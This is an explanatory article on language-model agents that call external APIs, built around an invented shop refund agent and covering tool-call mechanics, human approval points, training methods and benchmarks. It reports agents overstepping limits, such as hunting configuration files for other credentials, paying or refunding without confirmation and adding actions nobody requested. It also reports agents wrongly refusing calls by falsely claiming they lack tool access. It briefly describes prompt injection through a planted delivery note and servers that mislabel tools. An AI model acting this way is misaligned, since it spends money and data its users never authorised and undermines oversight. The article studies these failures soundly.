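# Language-model agents that call external APIs without human checks

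## How a language model calls an API and where a person can check it

An application programming interface (API) is a defined way for one program to request data or an action from another. A phone app can use a weather service's API to fetch a forecast, and a shop's website can use a payment company's API to charge a card. The API defines which operations are available, what information each one needs and what it returns. APIs that handle money or private data usually also require a credential, which is a key or token that lets a program act on an account. A credential's scope is the set of actions it permits.

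A language model produces text in response to text, so on its own it can describe a refund but not make one. Developers let it act through tool calls (also known as function calls), structured requests in which the model names a function or API and fills in its arguments. A separate program, the host, runs the model, reads its requests and carries them out. An agent is a language model that a host runs in a loop, returning the results of its calls to it as new text. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop to ReAct, a prompting method in which a model alternates between a thought, an action and an observation. Gorilla, the Berkeley project described in the next section, belongs to later work that trained models to write the calls more reliably.

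The running example is an invented refund agent for a shop. Customers write to it in a chat window, and it has four tools, for looking up orders, issuing refunds, emailing customers and editing customer records. The customer is the user, and the shop is the operator, which chose the tools and supplied the credentials. The shop also decides whether a clerk ever looks at any of the agent's calls.

### One tool call, step by step

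Suppose a customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived broken. The host sends the model that message with a description of each tool, which gives its name, a sentence or two on what it does, and the arguments it takes. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions enter the model's instructions as text and take up room there. The model never receives the code behind a tool, so a vague description can easily lead to a bad call. OpenAI suggests asking whether a human intern could use the function correctly given only what the model receives.

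The model first writes a call to look up the order. Once the order's details have come back, it writes a second call, in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "A-1042",
    "amount": 40.00,
    "currency": "GBP"
  }
}
```

The model contributes only these few lines, and no money has moved yet. The host checks that a function named issue_refund exists and that the arguments have the right types. It then attaches the shop's credential and sends the request to the payment company's API. The payment company moves the money and returns a result, perhaps a refund number and a status. The host adds that result to the conversation and runs the model again, and the model writes either another call (an email to the customer, say) or a closing reply. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the host's part as a short loop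 that repeats while the model's responses end in a tool call and stops when one ends in anything else, such as a finished answer or a refusal. One response can contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume it will.

The host's checks catch only some errors. A hallucinated call to an API that does not exist fails at once because the host has no function of that name, but a refund call for somebody else's order has the right form, so it goes through. When the application already has the order number, OpenAI advises developers to define a refund function with no parameters and have ordinary code supply the number, so that the model does not choose it.

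A valid credential also does not show that a call is proper. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that the person who requested the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. When the payment company receives a request with the shop's key, it cannot tell from the request whether a clerk or a model chose the amount, or whether the customer is entitled to the money.

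Because the model only writes the call, there is always an interval before the call takes effect in which a person or a piece of code can refuse it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the same division of labour: the model proposes, the surrounding software mediates, and the environment changes. Who controls the interval varies. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic's servers execute the call, and the result has usually come back before the developer's application receives the response. The application therefore cannot stop an individual call, and its developer has to decide beforehand whether to switch the tool on.

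### Hosts, servers and the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting hosts to services, so that each host doesn't need a custom connection to every service. Small programs called servers offer the tools, and a component of the host called a client handles the link to each server. The shop might run one server for its order database, another for payments and a third for email. The host requests a list of tools from each server. When the model writes a call, the host forwards the function name and arguments to the right server in a standard message.

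MCP is now very common. When its maintainers announced the current version, released on 28 July, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building with it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gathered 177,436 public MCP tools from two online sources. Citing that dataset, Surapani and colleagues note that a growing share of the tools act on the world.

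Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host keeps the full conversation and each server receives only the information it needs, which limits what a server can check. The shop's payment server gets an order number and an amount, so it can enforce a ceiling of £100 but cannot compare the refund with what the customer wrote. The host has to make that comparison, and the architecture also makes it responsible for consent and for the user's authorisation decisions. A server can still pause a call by replying that it needs input, and the host then sends the call again with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data.

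The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require a host to involve a person, so a host that runs every call unattended can still conform to it. The protocol's page on tools recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that hosts show confirmation prompts. It uses the word "SHOULD", which in technical standards marks a recommendation ("MUST" marks a requirement). The page also leaves the form of user interaction open.

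### Reads, reversible writes and irreversible actions

The refund agent's four tools differ in what a bad call would cost.

| Tool | Effect of a call | Group |
|---|---|---|
| look_up_order | Returns the items, price and delivery status | Read |
| edit_record | Changes a field such as a delivery address | Reversible write, if the shop keeps the old value |
| issue_refund | Sends money to the customer's card | Irreversible: once the money arrives, the shop can only ask for it back |
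| send_email | Sends the customer a message | Irreversible |

A change made with edit_record can be reversed only if something has kept the earlier state. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, before its release. OpenAI ran a version without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but OpenAI classed the other five as irreversible to some degree or possibly severe. One of those five was an email to the wrong recipient, and two were bulk removals of email labels, which are edits to records.

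API calls that only read data also carry risk, because whatever they return is added to the model's input. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox, which an agent reads and where a stranger can leave it instructions. Reading data can also be risky in combination with other tools. An agent that looks up an order sees the customer's address, and if it can also send email, it can pass the address on.

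MCP servers can attach four labels to their tools, which a March post by Model Context Protocol (2026) explains. The labels cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive or only add something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside parties. None of them covers whether a person can undo the call, so a shop that wants the sorting in the table has to do it itself. Sending an email adds a message and destroys nothing, so a server could accurately label it non-destructive. Changing an address overwrites the old one and counts as destructive, even where the shop can restore it in seconds. The labels are also only hints. A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files with it, so under the protocol, hosts should distrust labels from servers they have no reason to trust.

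### Where a person can act

People use "human in the loop" for different arrangements. Here it means that a person can act at one or more of four points in a run. A claim that an agent has a human in the loop is incomplete unless it specifies which points.

The earliest thing a person can check is the agent's plan. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which the agent drafts its steps in ordinary language, the user can edit them, and nothing runs until the user accepts. The refund agent's plan might be to look up the order, refund the kettle and email a confirmation. A clerk reading it could see that the customer wanted a replacement, not a refund, but could not catch a later error in the amount, such as 400 instead of 40, because the model has not generated the call's arguments yet.

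A person can refuse a call at the second point, approval before execution, when the host has the finished call but hasn't run it. How much this protects depends on what the person is approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval mechanisms and finds that several products, including ChatGPT Actions, tie approval to the tool rather than to the exact command. For the refund agent, that would mean permission to use issue_refund for any amount. The MCP page on tools recommends that hosts also show the inputs. Approval is still possible when the model writes a small program that makes many calls. Under OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, an approval setting on an MCP tool can pause the program until someone agrees to that call.

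A person can also watch the agent and interrupt it. Magentic-UI previews the agent's next actions in the browser and lets the user pause at any time. Operator stops by itself on some sensitive sites, such as email services, when the user stops paying attention. Watching and interrupting suits an agent that clicks through web pages better than one that calls APIs, since an API call can finish before anyone can interrupt it. An interruption mostly prevents later actions in the run. Zhu and Cai caution against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

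The last point at which a person can check a call is after it runs, when they can judge the result and sometimes reverse it. A clerk who reviews the day's calls each evening can restore an address that was changed by mistake, but can only follow up a wrong email with another one.

Working developers already check agents at most of these four points. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents and found that they planned with the agent, monitored it as it ran and reviewed its work afterwards. The users also set limits before giving it any task. These limits are a form of human control, but they fall outside the four points because the person sets them without seeing any particular call. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so the interviews are better evidence that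 these habits exist than of how common they are.

An operator can set each point separately in the host and vary the settings by task and by tool, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) observes. The shop could let lookups run freely, require a clerk's approval for every refund over £50, and leave record edits to the evening review. Anthropic made a change of this kind to Claude Code, its coding agent, on 14 August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans no longer ask the user to approve each action. Another language model checks the calls as a classifier, and the host returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three calls in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic made the change partly because people approve nearly everything, which a later section examines. One team at Adobe runs Claude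 Code this way, and its engineers review the finished code changes instead of approving individual calls.

More operators will probably face that choice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the view that nobody can approve every action once agents take long chains of them, and recommends mixing approval, monitoring and batch review according to an action's risk and reversibility. An operator can set each point of checking separately, but one is a poor substitute for another. For example, if the shop drops approval for send_email, no later check can replace it.

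### Four sources of a harmful call

Later sections refer to four of the reasons a tool call can do harm. Three come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account that draws on the company's incident log.

- **A mistake.** The agent misjudges the situation, as when it takes a shared resource for a test copy. The refund agent confuses two orders and refunds the wrong one.
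- **Initiative beyond what the user authorised.** The agent has the goal right and goes too far in pursuing it. In one of Anthropic's cases an agent met a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials. The refund agent might refund a late parcel when the customer had only asked where it was.
- **Planted instructions.** In a prompt injection, someone puts text into material that the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. A delivery note in the order database could tell the refund agent to email the customer's order history to an outside address.
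- **A harmful request from the user.** A customer claims a refund for a kettle that arrived in perfect condition. The model and the tools all work as designed.

The category of harmful requests comes from OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which sorts risks by whether the user, the model or the website is at fault. Anthropic's fourth entry is instead a model that pursues a goal of its own. In a log of calls, such a model's actions could look much like unauthorised initiative, and Anthropic defends against both by blocking the action.

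The source of a harmful call also affects who can stop it. A customer can catch a mistake in the delivery address if they see it before the agent saves it. But if the customer is lying about the kettle, they will approve the refund, and only someone at the shop has a reason to refuse it.

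## How models are trained to call APIs

Training shapes the calls a model writes before a host or a clerk can check them. For the earliest agents, developers only described the tools in the prompt and left the model's parameters unchanged. Hu and colleagues trace how researchers moved from there to training on examples of correct calls, in about 2023, and then to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. In both kinds of training, somebody has to decide what counts as a good call. The shop's refund agent will tend to write the kind of call that training rewarded, whether or not the shop would have wanted it.

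### Toolformer

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught a model to use tools without thousands of human-labeled examples. They showed GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a few handwritten examples for each tool. GPT-J then went through a large collection of ordinary web text, picked places where a call might help, and wrote candidate calls. The researchers ran these calls and kept the ones whose results made the next words easier to predict. For example, in a sentence reporting that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, the call `Calculator(400 / 1400)` returns 0.29, which helps the model predict "29%".

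Schick and colleagues measured how badly GPT-J predicted the next five tokens (words or pieces of words), a quantity called the loss. L⁺ is the loss when GPT-J is given both the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of the losses with no call and with the call but not its result. A call stayed in the text only if including its result reduced the loss enough for L⁻ − L⁺ to reach a set threshold. They then fine-tuned GPT-J (trained it further) on the text with the remaining calls inserted. On three sets of fill-in-the-fact questions, the fine-tuned model beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 5.2 to 18.6 points. It also beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger.

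API calls that improve a model's predictions are usually sensible, but not always. One candidate call searched Wikipedia for "Fast train success" and returned a passage about a 1971 hit single. The passage was unrelated to the text but still lowered the loss.

Schick and colleagues could run every candidate call because their five tools (question answering, Wikipedia search, a calculator, a translator and a calendar) only return information. The same procedure would be unsafe with issue_refund, since every candidate call would issue a real refund. Because the method generated the calls for each tool separately, Toolformer also never learned to feed the result of one call into another, so it could not have looked up an order and then refunded it.

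### Gorilla's training data

In 2023, a prompt could easily hold descriptions of five tools but not a catalogue of many hundreds, and many entries in such a catalogue do nearly the same job. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023), from Berkeley and Microsoft Research, trained a model to pick the right entry. They took their APIs from three public hubs where programmers find machine-learning models, and each API call is a line of Python that loads one model. The dataset, APIBench, has 1,645 entries: 94 from TorchHub, 626 from TensorFlow Hub and 925 from HuggingFace. HuggingFace hosted about 200,000 models, and the team took only the most popular in each category. Each entry records the call, its arguments, what the model does and how well it performs.

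The team then needed requests that these calls would answer. They wrote 18 examples by hand and used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to generate the rest. For each API, they gave GPT-4 three of the examples and the API's documentation, and asked it to write realistic requests without naming the API or hinting at it. GPT-4 wrote ten requests per API, which produced 16,450 pairs of request and call.

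Patil and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, on these pairs to make two versions of Gorilla. One was trained on prompts that contained only the instruction, so it had to produce the call from memory. The other was trained on prompts that also contained the documentation entry for the right API, after a line telling the model to use it for reference.

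### One instruction and its call

In one of the dataset's examples, an engineer at Uber wants to pick out pedestrians and cars in an image of a street. The attached documentation describes HybridNets, a model that detects traffic, and the correct answer loads it:

```python
torch.hub.load('datvuthanh/hybridnets', 'hybridnets', pretrained=True)
```

To score an answer, Patil and colleagues turn it into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of the code with the function at the top and its arguments on branches below. A program then searches the dataset for matching branches. For TorchHub, it compares the function, the repository and the model name, but ignores `pretrained=True` because that argument is optional. The answer is correct if it matches the entry for HybridNets.

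Suppose the model had instead written `torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121')`. That line loads a real model, but one that labels a whole image. It matches a different entry in the dataset, so it counts as a wrong call. If the model had made up a repository, the program would find no match and count the call as hallucinated. This definition is slightly too broad for HuggingFace, where the program would also count a call to a real model as hallucinated if that model weren't among the 925 in the dataset.

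### Accuracy without documentation

The version of Gorilla trained without documentation produced these results when it had only the instruction to go on:

| Outcome | TorchHub | HuggingFace | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 59.13% | 71.68% | 83.79% |
| Hallucinated call | 6.98% | 10.95% | 5.40% |
| Wrong call | 33.87% | 17.36% | 10.80% |

These were good scores for 2023. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B made no correct calls on any hub. GPT-4 was correct 38.70%, 19.80% and 18.20% of the time across the three hubs, and it hallucinated 78.65% of its calls on TensorFlow Hub. GPT-4 even had an advantage on HuggingFace, where it only had to name the right category of model.

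Much of Gorilla's lead came from being trained on the expected answer format. In the NeurIPS 2024 version of *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with three worked examples in its prompt. Its accuracy on TensorFlow Hub rose from 18.20% to 77.37%, and on TorchHub it matched Gorilla's 75.80%. Gorilla's TorchHub and HuggingFace scores in that comparison differ from those in the table above, so small gaps in either set of results deserve little weight. Gorilla had also probably been trained on most of the test APIs, because the team divided individual pairs of instruction and call into training and test sets. With ten instructions for each API, nearly every API would have had some in the training set.

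In the conclusion of their 2023 paper, Patil and colleagues wrote that Gorilla generates reliable calls "without hallucination", but between 5% and 11% of the calls in their table are hallucinated. The version trained with documentation hallucinated no calls, but only on TorchHub and with a good source of documentation, and at least a third of those calls were still wrong. The NeurIPS version of the paper omits the phrase from its conclusion, although Patil's doctoral dissertation, *Teaching Large Language Models to Use Tools at Scale* (2024), repeats it.

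For the refund agent, wrong calls are more worrying than hallucinated ones because they pass the host's checks, so a model that hallucinates less can still do a lot of harm.

The team also tested requests with a condition attached, such as an image classifier with at least 80% accuracy on a standard test. With no API documentation in the prompt, Gorilla met the condition 47.88% of the time, compared with 43.66% for both GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. A model could also fail to follow a refund limit in its prompt, which is one reason for the shop to enforce the limit in ordinary code as well.

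### What happens when the documentation is wrong

APIs change faster than anyone can retrain a model, so Patil and colleagues wanted Gorilla to work from current documentation. A search program called a retriever picks one entry from the documentation and adds it to the prompt. The team tried BM25, a standard keyword search, and GPT-Index, which searches with an OpenAI model. They also tried an "oracle" that always supplies the right entry, to see how much a perfect search would help. The table shows the share of correct calls.

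| Gorilla's training | Documentation in the test | TorchHub | HuggingFace | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without documentation | None | 59.13% | 71.68% | 83.79% |
| Without documentation | Keyword search | 37.63% | 11.28% | 34.30% |
| Without documentation | Always the right entry | 54.83% | 45.58% | 82.91% |
| With documentation | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With documentation | Keyword search | 40.32% | 17.04% | 41.89% |
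| With documentation | GPT-Index | 61.82% | 47.46% | 64.96% |
| With documentation | Always the right entry | 67.20% | 91.26% | 94.16% |

When the prompt included the correct documentation entry, the version trained with documentation gave the best results on every hub. Without an entry, it failed completely and hallucinated practically every call. It had apparently learned to take calls from the documentation without retaining usable knowledge of the APIs. For the version trained without documentation, extra text in the prompt mostly lowered accuracy. On HuggingFace, even the correct entry cut its accuracy from 71.68% to 45.58%.

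Keyword search made both versions much less accurate. The version trained with documentation still rarely hallucinated calls (between 2.77% and 6.42%), but wrong calls made up 55.37% of the total on TorchHub, 76.55% on HuggingFace and 55.32% on TensorFlow Hub. This is probably because the search often returned the entry for a real but unsuitable model, and Gorilla copied the call from it.

This suggests that a model taught to follow the documentation it receives will follow wrong documentation too. That is an inference, since Patil and colleagues never gave Gorilla deliberately false entries, and they would probably dispute it. In the 2024 version, they argue that training with imperfect search results teaches a model to judge whether a document is relevant and to fall back on its own knowledge if it isn't. In their example, Gorilla ignores an entry for an unfamiliar network, "ResNet-60",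 and stays with ResNet-50. But the training run they report always used the right entry, so the model got no practice in rejecting a bad one. A model that scores zero without documentation also has little knowledge to fall back on.

In another example from the Gorilla paper, the retrieved entry pointed to NVIDIA's repository instead of PyTorch's, and Gorilla's call changed to match. The paper presents this as a strength, and it is useful when a supplier moves its API, but it also lets anyone who can edit the documentation redirect the call. An honest mistake in the documentation could also change the call. If the description of issue_refund wrongly stated that amounts are in pence, the agent would probably write 4000 to refund a £40 kettle, and the call would still be valid.

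Patil describes a partial remedy called RAFT. Most of its training prompts mix irrelevant documents with the right one, and some omit the right one. Training with only the right document gave worse results. RAFT should help models handle poor search results, but noticing an error in a relevant document is harder than rejecting an irrelevant one.

### What Gorilla did not test

All of the scores above are for calls as written, not as executed. In 2023 Patil and colleagues mentioned a system for executing the calls but did not study execution. The 2024 version of *Gorilla* adds a small manual check of 100 random outputs. Of these, 78 named the right API, and the syntax-tree program and the human judges rejected the same 22. Only 72 ran successfully. The team traced the difference to the code around the call, such as passing a single number to a function that needed a list.

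The check is decent evidence that syntax-tree matching can identify which API a model has chosen. It provides no evidence about harm, because loading the wrong machine-learning model does little more than waste a download, and nothing in APIBench moves money or contacts anyone. Each task takes a single call, and each instruction was written to fit an API in the dataset, so no task required Gorilla to decline or ask a question.

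Later work from the same group filled some of these gaps. OpenFunctions-v2, a successor to Gorilla, receives descriptions of the available functions in its prompt, as today's agents do. According to Patil, its 65,283 training examples include some where none of the functions can do the job and the correct output is an error message. The team also changed function names during training so that the model could not memorise which name goes with which request. A later section covers GoEX, another of the group's systems, which executes calls and tries to undo them.

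### From single calls to simulated tasks

ToolLLM extended training from single calls to sequences of calls. According to *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), the project collected thousands of real web APIs and generated multi-step solutions with a depth-first search, which follows one series of calls as far as it will go and backs up to try another if it fails. The training examples therefore showed a model how to use the result of one call when writing the next.

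Real APIs change, and practising on those that take actions would issue real refunds and send real emails. Many newer projects therefore simulate the whole setting, including the tools, the database behind them, the customer's request and a way to check the outcome. The complete record of an attempt, with every message, call and result, is called a trajectory.

*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training pipeline for an open-weight model from the Chinese company Meituan. The developers built simulated environments in 33 domains. For each, they defined the tools, database contents and goals together so that tasks would require calls that depend on each other. Tasks range from a short dialogue to a long series of turns, and a task can have several correct solutions.

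The developers then kept only the trajectories that reached the intended final state. Even a successful trajectory can contain bad steps, so they masked failed calls and badly formatted turns. The model still reads masked turns as part of the conversation, but it is not trained to produce similar ones. If a simulated refund agent mistypes an order number, gets an error and then looks up the right order, the model can learn the correction without learning the typing error.

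Models trained on such data do well on benchmarks. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 30,395 trajectories with outcomes verified by programs. Its score rose from 52.4 to 88.2 on τ²-bench, which tests agents in conversations with a simulated customer, and from 16.9 to 56.2 on MCP-Atlas, another tool-use benchmark. The model also beat another from the same family that has 16 times as many parameters. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes training on a larger and apparently less selective set of 161,608 simulated examples. That model scored 60 on τ²-bench without reinforcement learning dedicated to tool use.

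### Reinforcement learning and what it rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task in a simulated environment, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Hu and colleagues attribute the shift towards reinforcement learning to the fact that fixed examples give a model little practice in exploring or in recovering from its own errors. One method they describe, ReTool, trains a model to recognise when it needs a tool and when it can answer without one.

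Reinforcement learning depends on how the model's responses are scored. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way to score them. Each training item stores a reference call, the result the tool should return and a reference answer. The method then makes the item harder, for example by adding irrelevant tools, rewording the request or having the tool return an error. If the right call and answer stay the same, a program can compare the model's output with the reference. If the right answer changes, perhaps because the request now leaves out a detail the tool needs, a language model judges the response.

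In the broken kettle example, the reference call would be a £40 refund on order A-1042. A model that writes this call immediately would match it. A model that asks a clerk first might also match it, but it would earn nothing extra for asking unless the developer had made the question part of the correct answer. A check on the final state has a similar gap because it misses errors in anything it doesn't inspect. If the simulated shop keeps no record of sent mail, an agent can email the wrong customer and still get full marks. Kovalenko and Redchych mention other methods that reward a model for making fewer calls. These save time and money but could discourage an agent from checking an order again before it issues a refund.

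Developers can reward an agent for restraint if they specify what it must not do. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) trains small agents with task-specific rubrics that list subgoals, required interactions and forbidden behaviour. One task forbids the agent to use a transcription tool on recordings longer than 90 seconds. A shop could similarly forbid refunds before confirmation. The agent would then practise following that rule, but not rules missing from the rubric.

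### Training on the effects of tools

In October 2026, Kovalenko and Redchych of the Czech Technical University in Prague tested a more general approach, training small models to recognize what kind of effect a call has and behave accordingly. Every tool in their simulated environment, EffectWorld, has one of four labels: it only computes something, it reads data, it makes a change that someone can correct later, or it is "destructive". Destructive actions are those nobody can take back, including emails, payments and refunds. This definition is closer to what the shop needs than MCP's "destructive" label, which leaves out most emails.

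The labels allow a program to check an agent's behaviour without a human or a language model as judge. The program replays the calls and checks that each destructive call followed a proposal the user had confirmed, that the agent read the relevant data before changing it, and that the agent did not repeat an action that would take effect a second time, such as a payment. The model does not normally see the labels, but its prompt states the rules in words.

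The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters. Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned it on solutions to 2,988 office tasks involving calendars, email, contacts and to-do lists, mixed with about 15,000 public examples of tool use. They tested it on 498 new tasks of the same kinds and on 775 harder tasks, about half of which were of unfamiliar kinds. Finally, they tested it in an online shop, with 547 tasks and 17 tools that were not in the training data.

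| Version of Qwen3-4B | Familiar office tasks | Harder office tasks | Shop tasks | Unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 51.7% | 74.4% | 7 |
| After training | 99.2% | 81.5% | 82.6% | 24 |
| Same, with effects in the tool descriptions | 99.2% | 81.2% | 83.9% | 19 |
| Same, with extra examples of declining | 99.0% | 83.0% | 73.9% | 64 |

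On familiar office tasks, the trained model made practically no destructive calls without confirmation, compared with 94 by the original model. It also completed nearly every task and used far fewer words.

The habit of asking for confirmation did not carry over properly to the shop. Overall success rose, but unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds also rose, from 7 to 24. Performance fell most on purchases, where the original model handled 75% correctly and the trained versions only 21% to 39%, because they paid without asking in about half or more of the cases. In one example, the user then complained about the wording of the answer, and the agent bought the item again. The trained versions also handled address changes worse, because they skipped reading the order first.

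Kovalenko and Redchych think the model had associated confirmation with the names of the office tools. To counter this, they wrote each tool's effect into its description and renamed the office tools in a third of the simulated examples. Unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, a difference too small to rule out chance. They suspect the model needs to see destructive tools under many more names.

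The trained model was also too ready to use tools that sounded relevant but could not do the job, so the researchers added 1,500 examples in which the right response was to decline. This worked on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark described in the next section. In the shop, however, unconfirmed actions jumped to 64, and success on refunds of delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%. The researchers think that practice in choosing between calling and declining made the agent less likely to ask before acting.

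They also tried methods that train on pairs of good and bad actions, and concluded that, overall, the bad examples did not improve success on the held-out tasks. One of these methods, direct preference optimisation, did cut unconfirmed actions in the shop to five, but its success rate was 67.1%, against 83.7% for a comparison model that had the same amount of further training on good examples only. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the task, and a shop might well accept more unfinished refunds in return for fewer unauthorised ones.

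Public training data can teach a model to refuse calls it should make. An earlier version of the trained model did almost perfectly on familiar office tasks, but on the Berkeley benchmark it answered 374 of 400 simple requests without making the necessary call. In 255 of those answers, it wrote that it had no access to the tool it had just been given. Kovalenko and Redchych traced this to stock refusals in the public examples, and removing them solved most of the problem. A later section covers how fine-tuning can also make a model refuse less.

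Three other small models also took more unconfirmed actions after training, with the number in the shop rising from one or two to between 6 and 45. This comparison is weakened by the fact that the models completed few shop tasks before training and so had fewer chances to pay for anything. All the models in the study had at most four billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger ones behind most commercial agents. The simulated user also approved every proposal it recognised, including proposals to act on the wrong item, so the study cannot show how many errors a real customer would have caught.

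Using larger models has not solved the problem of effects either. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Jiapeng Li, who tested frontier agents in cases where the first attempt at a change was still pending or the same request had arrived twice. The agents repeated the change in 56% to 74% of those cases, which for the shop would mean paying for the same kettle twice.

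## Measuring whether the calls are right

Before a shop lets an agent issue real refunds, it can test the agent on simulated customers. The simplest tests compare individual calls with an answer key. More realistic tests let the agent finish a task and then check the simulated shop's records. An agent can score well on either kind of test and still make errors that a shop would find only by checking its bank statement.

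### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The group behind Gorilla also runs the standard test of tool calls, described in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Its tasks use a mix of expert-curated and user-contributed functions. The simplest tasks need a single call, such as one order lookup. Others require the model to choose among several functions or to write parallel calls, which are several calls in one response, such as refunds for two separate orders. A program checks the calls with syntax-tree matching, as in Gorilla, without running them.

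In some tasks, none of the functions the model is given can do what the user wants, and the model passes by making no call. The refund agent would face such a task if a customer asked it to reset a password. Multi-turn tasks are harder because the model has to keep track of what its earlier calls changed. Some of them also lack a function or detail the model needs.

The documentation of EvalScope, an open-source testing toolkit, gives the weighting for version 4, the current one:

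| Part of the score | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40% | Search the web, and store and retrieve information in a memory |
| Multi-turn | 30% | Handle a series of requests, sometimes with a function or detail missing, or with a long text to read |
| Live | 10% | Write single or parallel calls to functions that users contributed |
| Non-live | 10% | Write single or parallel calls to functions that experts curated |
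| Hallucination | 10% | Make no call when no function fits |

On the leaderboard, "hallucination" means calling a function that does not fit, whereas in Gorilla it means calling an API that does not exist.

The overall score is a poor guide for the shop. Two fifths of it comes from web search and memory, and the refund agent has tools for neither. A model that never refrained from making a call in the hallucination part could still score 90. In May 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* announcement reported 75.0 for Qwen3.7-Max, but readers can't tell from that figure alone whether the model lost the other 25 points on failed web searches or on calls that nobody wanted.

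The tasks with missing details are probably the most relevant to refunds, since customers often forget their order number. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, cites a study in which models tended to invent a plausible value for a missing detail instead of asking for it.

### Checking the final state

Many tasks have several good solutions, and a customer cares more about getting the right refund than about which calls produced it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores agents on the result of a whole conversation. A language model plays the customer, and the agent gets a set of API tools and a written policy. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends this design for reliability testing because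 the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation.

The original 165 tasks cover an airline and an online shop much like the one in this example. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of them. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, reports in *𝜏-knowledge* that frontier models now routinely score above 80% in these two domains and in a later one on telecom support. Scores from different years are not strictly comparable, because Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the version released in March 2026, corrected tasks whose expected actions were wrong or ambiguous. Some of the failures recorded earlier were therefore due to errors in the answer key.

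The March version also added banking tasks, in which the agent has to find the rules in 698 internal documents. These tasks take 9.5 tool calls on average. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of them, and the best in the *𝜏³-Banking* results from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, was Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%. Sierra found that many models carried out the expected actions and then added others the customer had not asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside an order for a replacement card. Comparing databases catches these extra actions, which a test that only looked for the replacement card would miss.

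Other benchmarks check for side effects explicitly. AppWorld, which *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) compares with τ-bench, has 750 tasks across nine simulated apps and tests for unintended changes as well as completion. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers a simulated company with 47 apps. In one task, a sale to Meridian Corp has closed and the agent has to notify the right team. The records contain three customers with nearly the same name, an outdated exchange rate and an outdated customer tier, and the routing policy is in an email. To pass, the agent must mark the right deal as won, send the correct details to two teams, and send no notice to three others, so it can't pass by emailing everybody.

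AutomationBench is closer to unattended work than most tests, because the agent cannot ask questions and no person is involved. A task counts as complete only if every check passes. The best model for customer support, Gemini 4 Carbon, completes 46% of tasks, and the best scores for marketing and operations are both 68%.

A more generous scoring rule gives much higher scores on the same tasks. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for each objective completed, but no credit for a task in which the agent breaks a business rule. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% under this rule, although it fully completed only 41.6% of the tasks without a violation. By late November, Gemini 4 Neon led Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* ranking with 79.3%. It had completed 94% of all objectives, so it lost much of its score to broken rules. If the refund agent updates the record and emails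 the customer but never sends the money, partial credit makes the result look far better than it is.

Counting violations alone is no better. The models with the fewest violations on that ranking, at 0.00 per task, are small and old, such as Gemma 3 12B, and probably did too little to break any rules.

### Repeating the same task

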